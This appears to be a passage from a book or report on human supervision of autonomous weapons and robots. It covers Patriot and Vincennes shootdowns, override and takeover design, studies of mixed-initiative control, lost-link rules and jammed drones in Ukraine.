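According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, locked on to the F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

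According to The Aviationist, however, the command centre authorised the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the officer did not know that making a launcher ready was the last human decision before firing. A clear display of the batteries' mode, or a separate "fire" command, might have prevented the shot.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight, since there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

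### What the investigations found and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 sorties, but 2 of its 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. This share was high because real threats were rare, as with a runtime monitor's false alarms.

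The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system, improving communication between air defences and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. Training exercises had already shown that the identification system worked badly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

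The Air Force's immediate response to the second shootdown was stricter. It barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley noted that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for controllers to give that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so it is not known what harm the rule would have done.

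The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists later improvements, including satellite radios for battalion headquarters and better software for identifying and tracking aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and warning its crew of every kind of failure.

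The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong and began teaching crews to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers moved on before becoming experts, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have prevented many of the accidents in 2003, because they would still have had little time or information. Ding puts more blame on how the Army bought the system. Operators could not test the software properly until it was nearly finished, when fundamental changes were too expensive.

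### The USS *Vincennes*

One possible response to these accidents is to require a person to make every decision to fire. A person made that decision aboard the US cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the event from witness accounts and the ship's computer tapes.

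On 3 July, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by civilian and military aircraft. It flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Naval intelligence had warned of possible Iranian attacks that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield.

A crew member wrongly identified the airliner as an F-14. The crew member had left an identification device set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew on. The device probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main combat system, Aegis, never matched that signal to the airliner.

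The captain knew about the approaching aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. During that time, the crew was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor of the control room. An officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

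The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held off because there was no sign of a fighter's radar. Then a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the altitude on the console in front of them. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

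The ship fired two missiles when the airliner was about 10 nautical miles away. They hit it at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

Doctors who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit the attack they expect. Ding describes another possible explanation, that the computer gave the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen an aircraft that really was descending. An alert about the change of number might have prevented the confusion.

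The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. Senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about the importance of the altitude reports. General George Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe thought it probably made little difference, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both considered the captain's decision reasonable given what the crew had reported.

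The captain of the USS *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. People on the *Sides* saw that it was climbing, and some identified it as a civilian flight. One of them remembered telling a superior officer this, but the officer did not remember hearing it. The *Sides* was under less pressure because it was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not heading for it.

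Human decisions also failed in December 2024, when the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly fighter jets over the Red Sea. It shot down one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the control-room team could not help the captain regain it.

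These cases show that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard. They do not show how often people prevent wrongful attacks, because a decision not to fire rarely leads to an investigation. The day before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, another American ship, the USS *Halsey*, warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without firing. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly jet but did not shoot at it.

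### Is a veto real at machine speed?

Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon. American air defences officially operate under "positive human control", but Hawley found that this could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. The system is in practice fully automatic if its crew lacks the training to question it.

Critics of the veto can also point to the limited time available. Training can't help an operator who needs 20 seconds and has only 2. A longer window helps little without evidence that could change the operator's mind, and complacency makes the problem worse. The Tornado's attackers had a minute, more than twice the window in the 20 km example, but they could see little that contradicted the computer.

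One option is to make the machine wait longer before it acts. The British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado after a short delay, which is good evidence that waiting can help. But the weapon may lose the chance to fire again. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target. A battery that fires early, checks for a hit and fires again if necessary lets through 4% of missiles. If it waits until there is time for only one interceptor, it lets through 20%. Firing two at once reduces this to 4% if their failures are independent, but it uses more interceptors and puts friendly aircraft at greater risk if the target was misidentified.

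Detecting threats earlier can also give the operator more time. If the missile in the example passed a second radar 20 km further out, the operator would gain about 67 seconds. This requires reliable communication, which many Patriot units lacked in 2003. The second radar should be a different type, or at least not share the first one's faults, because the matching reports about the F/A-18 made the operators more confident in a mistake.

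Better displays can give the operator more usable time without any change to the radar. Crowe recommended that Aegis show on its large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. If this saved an officer 10 seconds of searching other displays, it would provide as much extra time as detecting a missile travelling at 300 metres per second 3 km further away.

The designer can also restrict where the weapon fires and what it fires at. A safe corridor or narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado. These limits work even if the operator is slow or distracted, but an enemy who discovers a corridor can send a missile through it, so commanders have to change the corridors often and tell both pilots and battery crews.

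The last option is to accept that people cannot veto some shots in time, and to allow full autonomy only against incoming munitions, such as missiles and shells. A munition has no one on board, and a ship or base under heavy attack may have no other defence. Hawley doubts human supervision but supports a high level of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because intervening in every shot could overwhelm operators. The law and military policy treat supervised defences of this kind more leniently than other autonomous weapons.

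This option is reasonable for a ship at sea with no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. It is riskier over a crowded battlefield, because the weapon could mistake an aircraft for a munition. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in its automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and its software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Commanders who allow such a mode therefore need to decide when aircraft are too close for it to be safe, and switch it off before an engagement leaves the operator only seconds to object.

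## Taking control and handing it back

When it is too late to veto an action, the supervisor can still override the robot, for example by stopping a delivery robot that has driven into a flower bed or steering one around roadworks its software cannot handle.

### Forms of override

An override can take several forms, and each requires something different from the robot:

| Override | Example for a delivery robot | What the robot must do |
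|---|---|---|
| Pause | Wait while an ambulance crew works on the pavement | Enter a safe state and store the unfinished task |
| Abort | Give up the delivery | End the task in a planned way, such as by bringing the parcel back |
| Redirect | Use the next crossing instead | Check that its battery is sufficient, then plan a new route |
| Withdraw a permission | Cross no more roads today | Cancel any crossing it has not started, and continue with work that needs none |
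| Take manual control | Drive past the roadworks by hand | Stop sending its own commands to the motors and follow the person's |

Manual control requires the most from the supervisor, who has to watch the video and steer until the robot can operate on its own. Each of the other overrides takes a single command, after which the robot moves by itself.

Teams in the Subterranean Challenge took control of their robots in several ways. In this contest, held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects, and only one person per team could control them. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a control station from which the supervisor could replace a robot's current behaviour with a high-level command. In another team's account, *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), the supervisor could set a goal by hand to make a robot inspect something more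 closely. Manual control was occasionally the only way to rescue a robot and get it exploring again.

A permission is difficult to withdraw once the robot has begun to use it, for instance when it is halfway across a road. The designer therefore has to set a point in each action after which the robot will finish it even if the permission is withdrawn. In the piracy mission, withdrawing the authorisation to attack should prevent any further shots, but the robot can keep following the merchant ship.

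### Why an emergency stop suits a cart and not an aircraft

An emergency stop usually cuts the power to the motors and applies the brakes, so it can work even if the robot's software has crashed. This suits a warehouse cart. If the cart is travelling at v = 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it at a = 2 metres per second squared, it stops within:

v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

The cart is then in a safe state. It may block an aisle, but it can stand there for hours without hurting anyone.

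Ignoring air resistance, a four-rotor drone that loses power 80 metres above the ground falls for about 4 seconds and hits the ground at over 140 km/h. If it was flying at 15 metres per second, it lands about 60 metres further on, where it may hit someone the supervisor could not see. A winged aircraft can glide without its engine but cannot stop in the air. The safe state for an aircraft is therefore a hover or a holding pattern, followed by a landing in a suitable place. Cutting the power in flight makes sense only if the alternatives are worse, for example if the aircraft is heading for a crowd and no longer responds to other commands.

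Cutting the power can also be unsafe for some ground robots. A walking robot may collapse if its leg motors lose power, and an arm may drop what it is holding. The designer may need a different kind of stop for each mission phase, such as cutting the power on a flat floor but keeping the motors on to hold the robot still on stairs.

Stopping a robot for safety can take it out of the rest of the mission. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) sent tracked and walking robots around a test course in Australia. A safety observer followed each robot and could press an emergency stop if it was about to damage itself or something else. After a safety-related stop, the robot stayed where it was until the mission ended. One robot fell into a ditch and lost ten and a half minutes of a 30-minute mission.

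One industrial standard in Mavridou and colleagues' collection allows a robot to resume autonomous operation after a failure only if someone deliberately restarts it from outside the space it shares with people. Otherwise, the robot might start moving while a worker is still beside it, fixing a problem such as a jammed wheel.

### A takeover step by step

A supervisor might take control of a delivery robot to drive it past roadworks. The takeover begins with a request from either the supervisor or the robot. A NASA standard requires a robot that exceeds its safety threshold to either protect itself, for instance by stopping, or ask the operator to take control safely.

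The robot should normally stop before control changes hands. If it kept moving at 1.5 metres per second while the supervisor took 6 seconds to understand the scene, it would travel 9 metres with nobody properly in charge.

To give the supervisor control, the software disconnects the robot's planner from the motors and connects the supervisor's controls. The motors should never receive commands from both. The software should also ignore the joystick until it is centered, because the robot could lurch forward if the supervisor is already pushing it.

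The supervisor and the robot then confirm who is in control. A US Federal Aviation Administration standard requires a system to indicate whether the person or the machine should perform an operation at a given time. Without that indication, each side may wait for the other to steer, or the supervisor may be wrong about the mode, as the officer was in the F/A-18 shootdown. If the supervisor does not confirm within a few seconds, the transfer has failed, and the robot should remain in its safe state and raise an alarm.

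During manual operation, the robot keeps tracking its position and mapping its surroundings, because it will need this information afterwards.

Before handing back control, the supervisor has to leave the robot somewhere it can operate on its own. In one of Robinson and colleagues' missions, a robot got through a narrow gap by itself but did not continue. The operator, who was not allowed to intervene, thought someone needed to drive it past a chair and a little further so that it would start generating tasks again.

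The robot's old plan may also be out of date. If the plan still includes a point on the near side of the roadworks, the robot may turn round and drive back to it. The robot should make a new plan from its current position, show the supervisor its next action and wait for approval before it moves. Any approval it received before the takeover should lapse, because the scene has changed.

### When person and robot both try to steer

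Some robots can take control back without being asked. This is useful if the supervisor has fallen ill or the link has failed, but the software may also take over while the supervisor is making a difficult turn. If the supervisor and the software then keep taking control back from each other, which engineers call "conflict for control", the robot may hit something.

Averaging the supervisor's and the software's steering commands can be worse than following either one. If the supervisor steers 30 degrees left to avoid a post and the software steers 30 degrees right, the average is straight ahead, into the post. The alternative is to let only one of them steer at a time and set rules for switching.

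Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, found that operators drove a simulated robot better when they could switch between manual and autonomous driving than when they had only one mode. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, then let the software switch modes as well.

Their software calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal and subtracts its actual speed. To ignore brief delays, it smooths the result:

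Eₜ = 0.06·eₜ + 0.94·Eₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the latest shortfall in speed and Eₜ is the smoothed shortfall. In the first version, the software switched control whenever the smoothed shortfall exceeded 0.07 metres per second, no matter who was driving. The largest shortfall it could register was 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot suddenly stopped, the smoothed shortfall would cross the limit after 20 readings.

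This version switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced the single limit with more gradual ones and programmed the software not to switch while the robot was reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably getting out of trouble.

The researchers tested the new version on 16 people from the earlier experiment, who drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, they added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made its autonomous driving worse. In another, they distracted the drivers by asking them to compare pictures of rotated objects.

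Twelve people, eight of them from the simulation, then drove a real robot along a university corridor and into offices. In each of three places, they looked for a hazard sign and a "victim", which was a toy meerkat if alive and a teddy bear if dead. They then marked what they had found on a floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces disrupted its laser. The average results of both experiments were:

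| | Manual driving only | Person can switch | Person and software can switch | Software can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | – | 418.5 seconds | 374.2 seconds | 392.3 seconds |
| Simulation: workload (0–100) | – | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Simulation: switches | – | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: time | 366.3 seconds | 327.9 seconds | 349.5 seconds | – |
| Real robot: workload (0–100) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 | – |
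| Real robot: switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 | – |

The simulation results seem to support letting the software switch. However, the same people had produced the "person can switch" results seven months earlier, so they may have improved with practice. When both could switch, on average the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, so it is hard to credit the software with the whole 44-second gain.

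The real-robot experiment was a fairer comparison because each person tried all three modes, in varying order. People were significantly faster when they could switch than when they could only drive manually. When the software could switch too, their times did not differ significantly from those in either of the other two modes.

Chiou and colleagues blamed a conflict for control between people and the software. Some people drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the software treated the detour as a failure to make progress, so it took over and they took control back. The switch counts fit this explanation. Of the 15.1 switches, the software made 3.4 and people made 11.7, more than the 9.1 they made when only they could switch. People took longer when the software switched more often, but this may be because it intervened more often with slow drivers.

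### Rules that take the driver into account

Two of the same researchers worked on a version that considers what the driver is doing. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, used a webcam to estimate from the angle of the driver's head whether the driver was watching the screen. The software also inferred the driver's destination from the robot's direction and its distance from possible goals. It then applied the first of these rules that fitted:

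1. If the driver is looking away and the robot is driving itself, leave the robot in control.
2. If the driver is looking away during manual driving, let the robot take over, unless it is standing still and the driver was exploring something.
3. If the driver is exploring by hand, do not interrupt.
4. If progress is poor and the robot is not reversing, switch control.

Thirteen people each drove a simulated robot through a disaster site once with the older software and once with the new version:

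| Average per person | Older software | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, as counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Switches of control | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time | 283 seconds | 272 seconds |

All the differences except the one in time were statistically significant. Total collisions fell from 16 with the older software to 3, and participants blamed most of the 16 on conflict over control. The experiment did not test the two additions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Head angle is also an imperfect measure, because a driver can face the screen while thinking about something else.

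These rules suit a search robot that can do little harm. They would be dangerous if the supervisor had taken control because the robot was about to hit someone, since the robot could take over again as soon as the supervisor glanced away. A robot that can cause serious harm should instead stop if the supervisor looks away or lets go of the controls, and drive itself again only after the supervisor deliberately hands back control.

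Panagopoulos and colleagues also mention a scheme in which control passes between the operator and the robot only if both agree. This could prevent many conflicts, but it should not apply to a stop command, because a faulty robot could then reject the command.

### Two takeovers underground

The final of the Subterranean Challenge, in September 2021, shows how much a few takeovers can achieve. Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, had 60 minutes to find 40 objects on an unfamiliar course with two walking and two wheeled robots. It scored a point each time it identified an object correctly and located it to within 5 metres. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) lists five occasions on which the supervisor took manual control after launching the robots:

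| Start (minutes and seconds) | Duration | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | 4 minutes | Enter a narrow cave passage | 2 points |
| 21:54 | 9 minutes 58 seconds | Cross a foggy tunnel | 6 points |
| 35:04 | 24 seconds | Keep a robot from leaving the course | Probably unnecessary |
| 39:24 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Walk down some stairs | Failed because of a poor radio link |
| 49:40 | 21 seconds | Keep a robot from leaving the course | Probably unnecessary |

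The cave and fog takeovers lasted 14 minutes in total and led to 8 of the team's 18 points, which helped it finish third. (The team's account is inconsistent about which of the two earned 6 points and which earned 2.)

Biggie and Heckman explain in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* why the robots would not have made these choices themselves. The software avoided the cave passage because a robot was more likely to get stuck or fall there, and the software could not plan a route through the fog. The supervisor thought that a large unexplored area might lie beyond the fog and accepted the risk. Taking such a risk is easier to justify when the worst likely outcome is a broken robot than when it affects other people's safety, as it does when a supervisor overrides a delivery robot's caution at a kerb.

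Once the robot had crossed the fog, the supervisor handed control back, and the robot explored several new areas by itself. The supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot only because the other three were working alone.

Manual control also needed a good link. The robots' live video, which the team had not originally planned to use, made up 41% of all the data they sent. On the stairs, the link was too unreliable for the supervisor to steer.

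The robots' software failed to report six objects that their cameras or other sensors could have detected. The supervisor received information about three of these but missed them because of the workload. Without the takeovers, the robots might also have found other objects in those 14 minutes, so the true gain may be smaller than eight points.

### When intervention helps and when it hurts

Robinson and colleagues compared missions with and without intervention. Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, ran 12 missions of 30 minutes on courses modelled on the Subterranean Challenge. The operators could intervene whenever they liked in half of the missions, and could only confirm what the robots had found in the rest.

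With intervention, the teams found 90 of 96 objects. Without it, they found 81, including two reported after time ran out. Seven of the extra objects came from one pair of missions on the same course, where an obstacle had created a narrow gap that kept the autonomous robots from exploring much of the course. They found 7 objects, while the team whose operator got a robot past the obstacle found 14. On most of the other courses, intervention made little difference.

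The operators drove the robots by hand for about two minutes per mission. They more often redirected the robots, such as by marking an area to search first. This took attention away from the robots' reports. The operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they could intervene, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not.

Intervention can also cause damage. One operator recalled an earlier cave mission in which the operators did not trust the robots and took manual control, and the robots rolled over and damaged their hardware. Another operator admitted to intervening more often because of a bad mood. After watching the autonomous missions, one operator concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to intervene.

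*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each person watched a recorded robot explore four simulated tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from there to see how much area the robot would cover.

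Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or approached a wall. Intermediate and experienced people usually gave it time to solve the problem itself. Overall, the robot covered significantly more area after their interventions than it did alone. Novices' interventions brought no significant improvement, and some made the robot's performance worse. In one tunnel, novices sent it into a narrow passage where it was likely to get stuck.

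Human judgement did not always help, even when the people were experienced. In another tunnel, the robot explored well until late in the mission, when it chose a long passage it had already searched over a short unexplored one. Few people noticed this mistake, and the robot covered more area alone than when any group intervened.

Confidence was again a poor guide to performance. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediate operators at 4.2. Only 19 people answered, including 7 novices, so these averages are rough.

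One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a robot stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible when a stuck robot does no harm, but a supervisor should immediately stop a robot that is about to enter a road and work out the problem afterwards.

Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. A company with inexperienced supervisors could therefore let them stop any robot at any time, but allow manual control only when the robot has asked for help or the supervisor has more training.

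### Making the override itself safe

Mavridou and colleagues stress that an override or shutdown must not accidentally harm people or the machine. One danger is that a remote driver reacts late. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the supervisor takes 1 second to react and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and another metre before it stops. At 1 metre per second, with the same brakes, it stops within a total of 1.75 metres. A lower speed limit during manual control is therefore a simple safeguard.

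The robot can also keep its automatic collision avoidance on while a person drives. But the supervisor may have taken over because that software made a mistake, such as treating fog as a wall. The supervisor then needs a way to switch it off, preferably with a separate command so that nobody does this by accident. The command should preferably also expire after a short time, in case someone forgets to switch collision avoidance back on.

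An attacker could use the override channel to take over the robot. The robot should check that each command comes from an authorised person and that nobody has altered it. Each command also needs a unique number or time stamp, so that the robot can reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Only one supervisor should have manual control at a time, and a log should show who gave each command.

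These checks must not slow down an emergency stop. A warehouse cart or delivery robot can have a stop button on its body that anyone nearby can press, since a false alarm usually delays the robot by only a few minutes. A remote command that stops a whole fleet, or any command that cuts a drone's power in flight, needs more protection.

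## When the link to the supervisor fails

Unless someone is close enough to press a button on the robot, an override has to travel over a communication link, usually radio. When that link fails (a lost link), the supervisor can no longer stop, redirect or steer the robot, which can only follow rules that people gave it beforehand.

A robot that needs its supervisor's approval for an action will not take that action if it receives no reply, but a robot that acts unless vetoed will go ahead. A human on the loop, who supervises by veto, is therefore out of the loop as soon as the link fails, unless the robot detects the failure and changes its behaviour.

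### What weakens a link

Seawater absorbs most radio waves within a few metres, so underwater robots usually communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A stop command takes 2 seconds to reach a robot 3 km away, but a photograph of 8 million bits takes about 27 minutes to send if the link carries 5,000 bits per second. The supervisor can still stop the robot but, without timely pictures, can't see whether there is a reason to.

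On land, hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block radio. Over flat ground, two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ (in metres) can reach each other up to a distance in kilometres of roughly:

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

With a ground antenna 4 metres high, the line-of-sight limit for a radio link is about 49 km for a drone flying at 100 metres and about 20 km for one flying at 9 metres. A drone 30 km away that descends for a closer look can therefore lose its link when the supervisor most needs its camera images.

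Jamming means transmitting noise on the link's frequencies. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a drone receives a signal 100 times stronger from a jammer 1 km away than from an equally powerful control station 10 km away. An armed drone usually gets closer to the enemy's jammers as it approaches its target, so its link is most likely to fail shortly before the attack. A jammer near the drone may also block commands to it without blocking the video it sends back, so the supervisor could see the drone making a mistake but be unable to stop it.

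The robot has to detect that the link has failed. The control station can send it a short signal every second, and the robot can treat the link as lost after several signals in a row are missed. Suppose one signal in ten goes missing at random. A robot that reacts after three missing signals will raise a false alarm about three times an hour, while one that waits for five will do so about once in 31 hours. The longer wait adds two seconds without supervision, in which a robot flying at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres.

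### Rules for a lost link

The designer can choose among several responses:

| Rule | What the robot does | Where it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts where it is | A cart in a warehouse aisle | It may halt in a road |
| Hold | Hovers, circles or waits for the link to return | Short interruptions | It uses up the battery |
| Return | Goes back to base, or to the last place with a good link | A hill or building blocks the signal | It needs to know its position |
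| Land | Comes down at the nearest suitable place | The battery is low | There may be people or water below |
| Continue within preset limits | Carries on with work that its orders allow without a person | Searching or mapping | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| End the mission | Gives up the task and makes itself and its cargo or weapon safe | The task is too dangerous without supervision | The owner may lose the robot |

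Designers can combine these rules. A drone might hold for two minutes, then return, and land early if it cannot reach home. Returning often restores the link, because the drone goes back through places where the link worked earlier. But a jammer may block satellite navigation as well as the control link, and without a position fix, the drone cannot reliably fly home. It then needs another way to find its position, or a rule that does not depend on knowing its position.

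### One delivery flight and one armed patrol

The right rule depends on what the robot is doing when the link fails. Suppose a drone delivers a parcel by lowering it on a line into a customer's garden, and a supervisor must first confirm that the garden is clear:

| Phase | Rule if the link fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to take off | Stay on the ground | It is already in a safe state |
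| Flying over houses | Hold briefly, then return by the planned route | Landing could hurt someone |
| Hovering above the garden, before approval | Keep the parcel, hold briefly, then return | Nobody has checked for children or pets |
| Lowering the parcel | Stop lowering, then pull the parcel up if the line is free | The approval covered a scene that nobody can see any more |
| Flying home | Continue | This is what the drone would do anyway |

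The drone might come down on a street if it stopped and landed in every phase, or lower a parcel onto a child if it always continued.

An armed drone that patrols a border has a different set of rules. It may only attack a target that a supervisor has approved:

| Phase | Rule if the link fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the patrol area | Hold at an agreed point, then return | It has no useful work to do yet |
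| Watching the area | Keep watching for 20 minutes with the weapon locked, then return | Its recordings may still be useful |
| Waiting for approval to attack | Treat the silence as a refusal | Nobody has agreed to the attack |
| Approved, but has not fired | Cancel the approval and lock the weapon | The supervisor can no longer withdraw it |
| Flying home | Continue along a route its own side expects | Friendly air defences might shoot at it elsewhere |

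The fourth rule is the most contentious. After a person approves a target, an ambulance may stop beside it, and a supervisor who has lost the link can neither see the ambulance nor call off the attack. A commander may still object that the target was already approved and that the enemy will escape. US policy takes a middle course. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the commander's intended time and area, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator.

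Cancelling the attack is harder if the drone is itself the weapon and is already diving at the target, because it then has only seconds to reach somewhere harmless to crash.

### Limits set before launch

Even without a link, people can keep some control over a robot by deciding beforehand where it may operate, for how long, what it may act on and how many times. The naval mission orders described earlier contain such limits. The ICRC wants a treaty that imposes them on every autonomous weapon the treaty does not ban, and that allows these weapons to be used only where no civilians are present. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks on these weapons, supports similar limits and a requirement that only a human can change a weapon's targets or mission.

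Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack military trucks on a road where a civilian vehicle appears once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one appears within t hours is:

1 − e^(−t/5)

That is 55% if the drone searches for four hours and about 10% if it searches for half an hour. Limiting the number of attacks doesn't make the first mistake less likely, but a drone that can attack only once cannot repeat it. Limiting the type of target helps most when few civilian objects look like the target, so it helps more with military radars than with trucks.

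A limit on area works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. Suppose that without satellite navigation its position error is 2% of the distance flown. After 10 km, it may be 200 metres from its estimated position. To keep attacks at least 300 metres from a village, the commander would have to draw the boundary 500 metres away.

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes a system of control based on such boundaries. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and set the highest level of autonomy allowed in each one for a limited time. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a drone could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher safety certificate could attack by itself, and other drones would need direct human control. The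 drone would change modes according to its position and clock, without needing a message. When the time limit expired, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

This would also record who set each limit and when, which would help investigators after a wrongful attack. Carey concedes that the hard part is keeping the map accurate as the battle moves. A broken link makes this harder. If, after launch, a hundred refugees walk into a cell marked empty, headquarters may correct its own map within a minute but cannot send the correction to the drone.

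Preset limits can therefore replace a supervisor's knowledge of things that change slowly, such as the location of a hospital or the edge of a town, but not the supervisor's ability to respond when soldiers surrender, a school bus breaks down next to a tank or a ceasefire begins. According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. That may be possible when the target is a radar on an empty hill, but it is much harder when the targets are people, who can lay down their weapons a second before the strike.

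Setting limits does not make an autonomous weapon a supervised one. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. However, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey argued at the talks that human control need not mean constant direct control in every phase.

### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

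Both sides in the war in Ukraine use jamming heavily. Carey cites Ukraine's drone commander, who describes a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming routinely cuts the links to drones flying there.

Both armies have responded with drones that finish an attack alone. An operator chooses the target and the software locks on to it, often hundreds of metres before impact. After that, the drone no longer needs a link. If it covers the last 400 metres at 20 metres per second, nobody can call it off for the final 20 seconds.

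Until recently, this was the only stage of an attack in which either side used machine vision on a large scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which retells a *New York Times* investigation. A fully autonomous drone would also choose the target, but The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes such drones as still rare. Carey's claim that the requirement for human approval of every attack is "effectively dead" is therefore premature for most drones in use, though it may describe where the war is heading.

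Some drones avoid jamming without relying on autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and gives off no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The cable limits how far a drone can fly and may snag or break, and each drone still needs an operator. But within the cable's reach, the operator can see the target and change the drone's course until the end of the flight.

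Jamming can also remove an attacker's control without stopping the attack. Kyiv uses one system to jam satellite navigation and another to jam radio control, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. On 2 December 2026, Russian attacks on the city killed at least nine people. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on defence technology, said that the drones getting through were guiding themselves and hitting Kyiv "practically 'at random'". This is one official's assessment, and a drone that guides itself does not necessarily choose its own target. If he is right, the jamming has protected particular targets but left the rest of the city exposed to drones that nobody can redirect.

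### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the magazine *New Scientist* published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Ten small drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, with no link to an operator. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drones, "Everything it sees will be killed."

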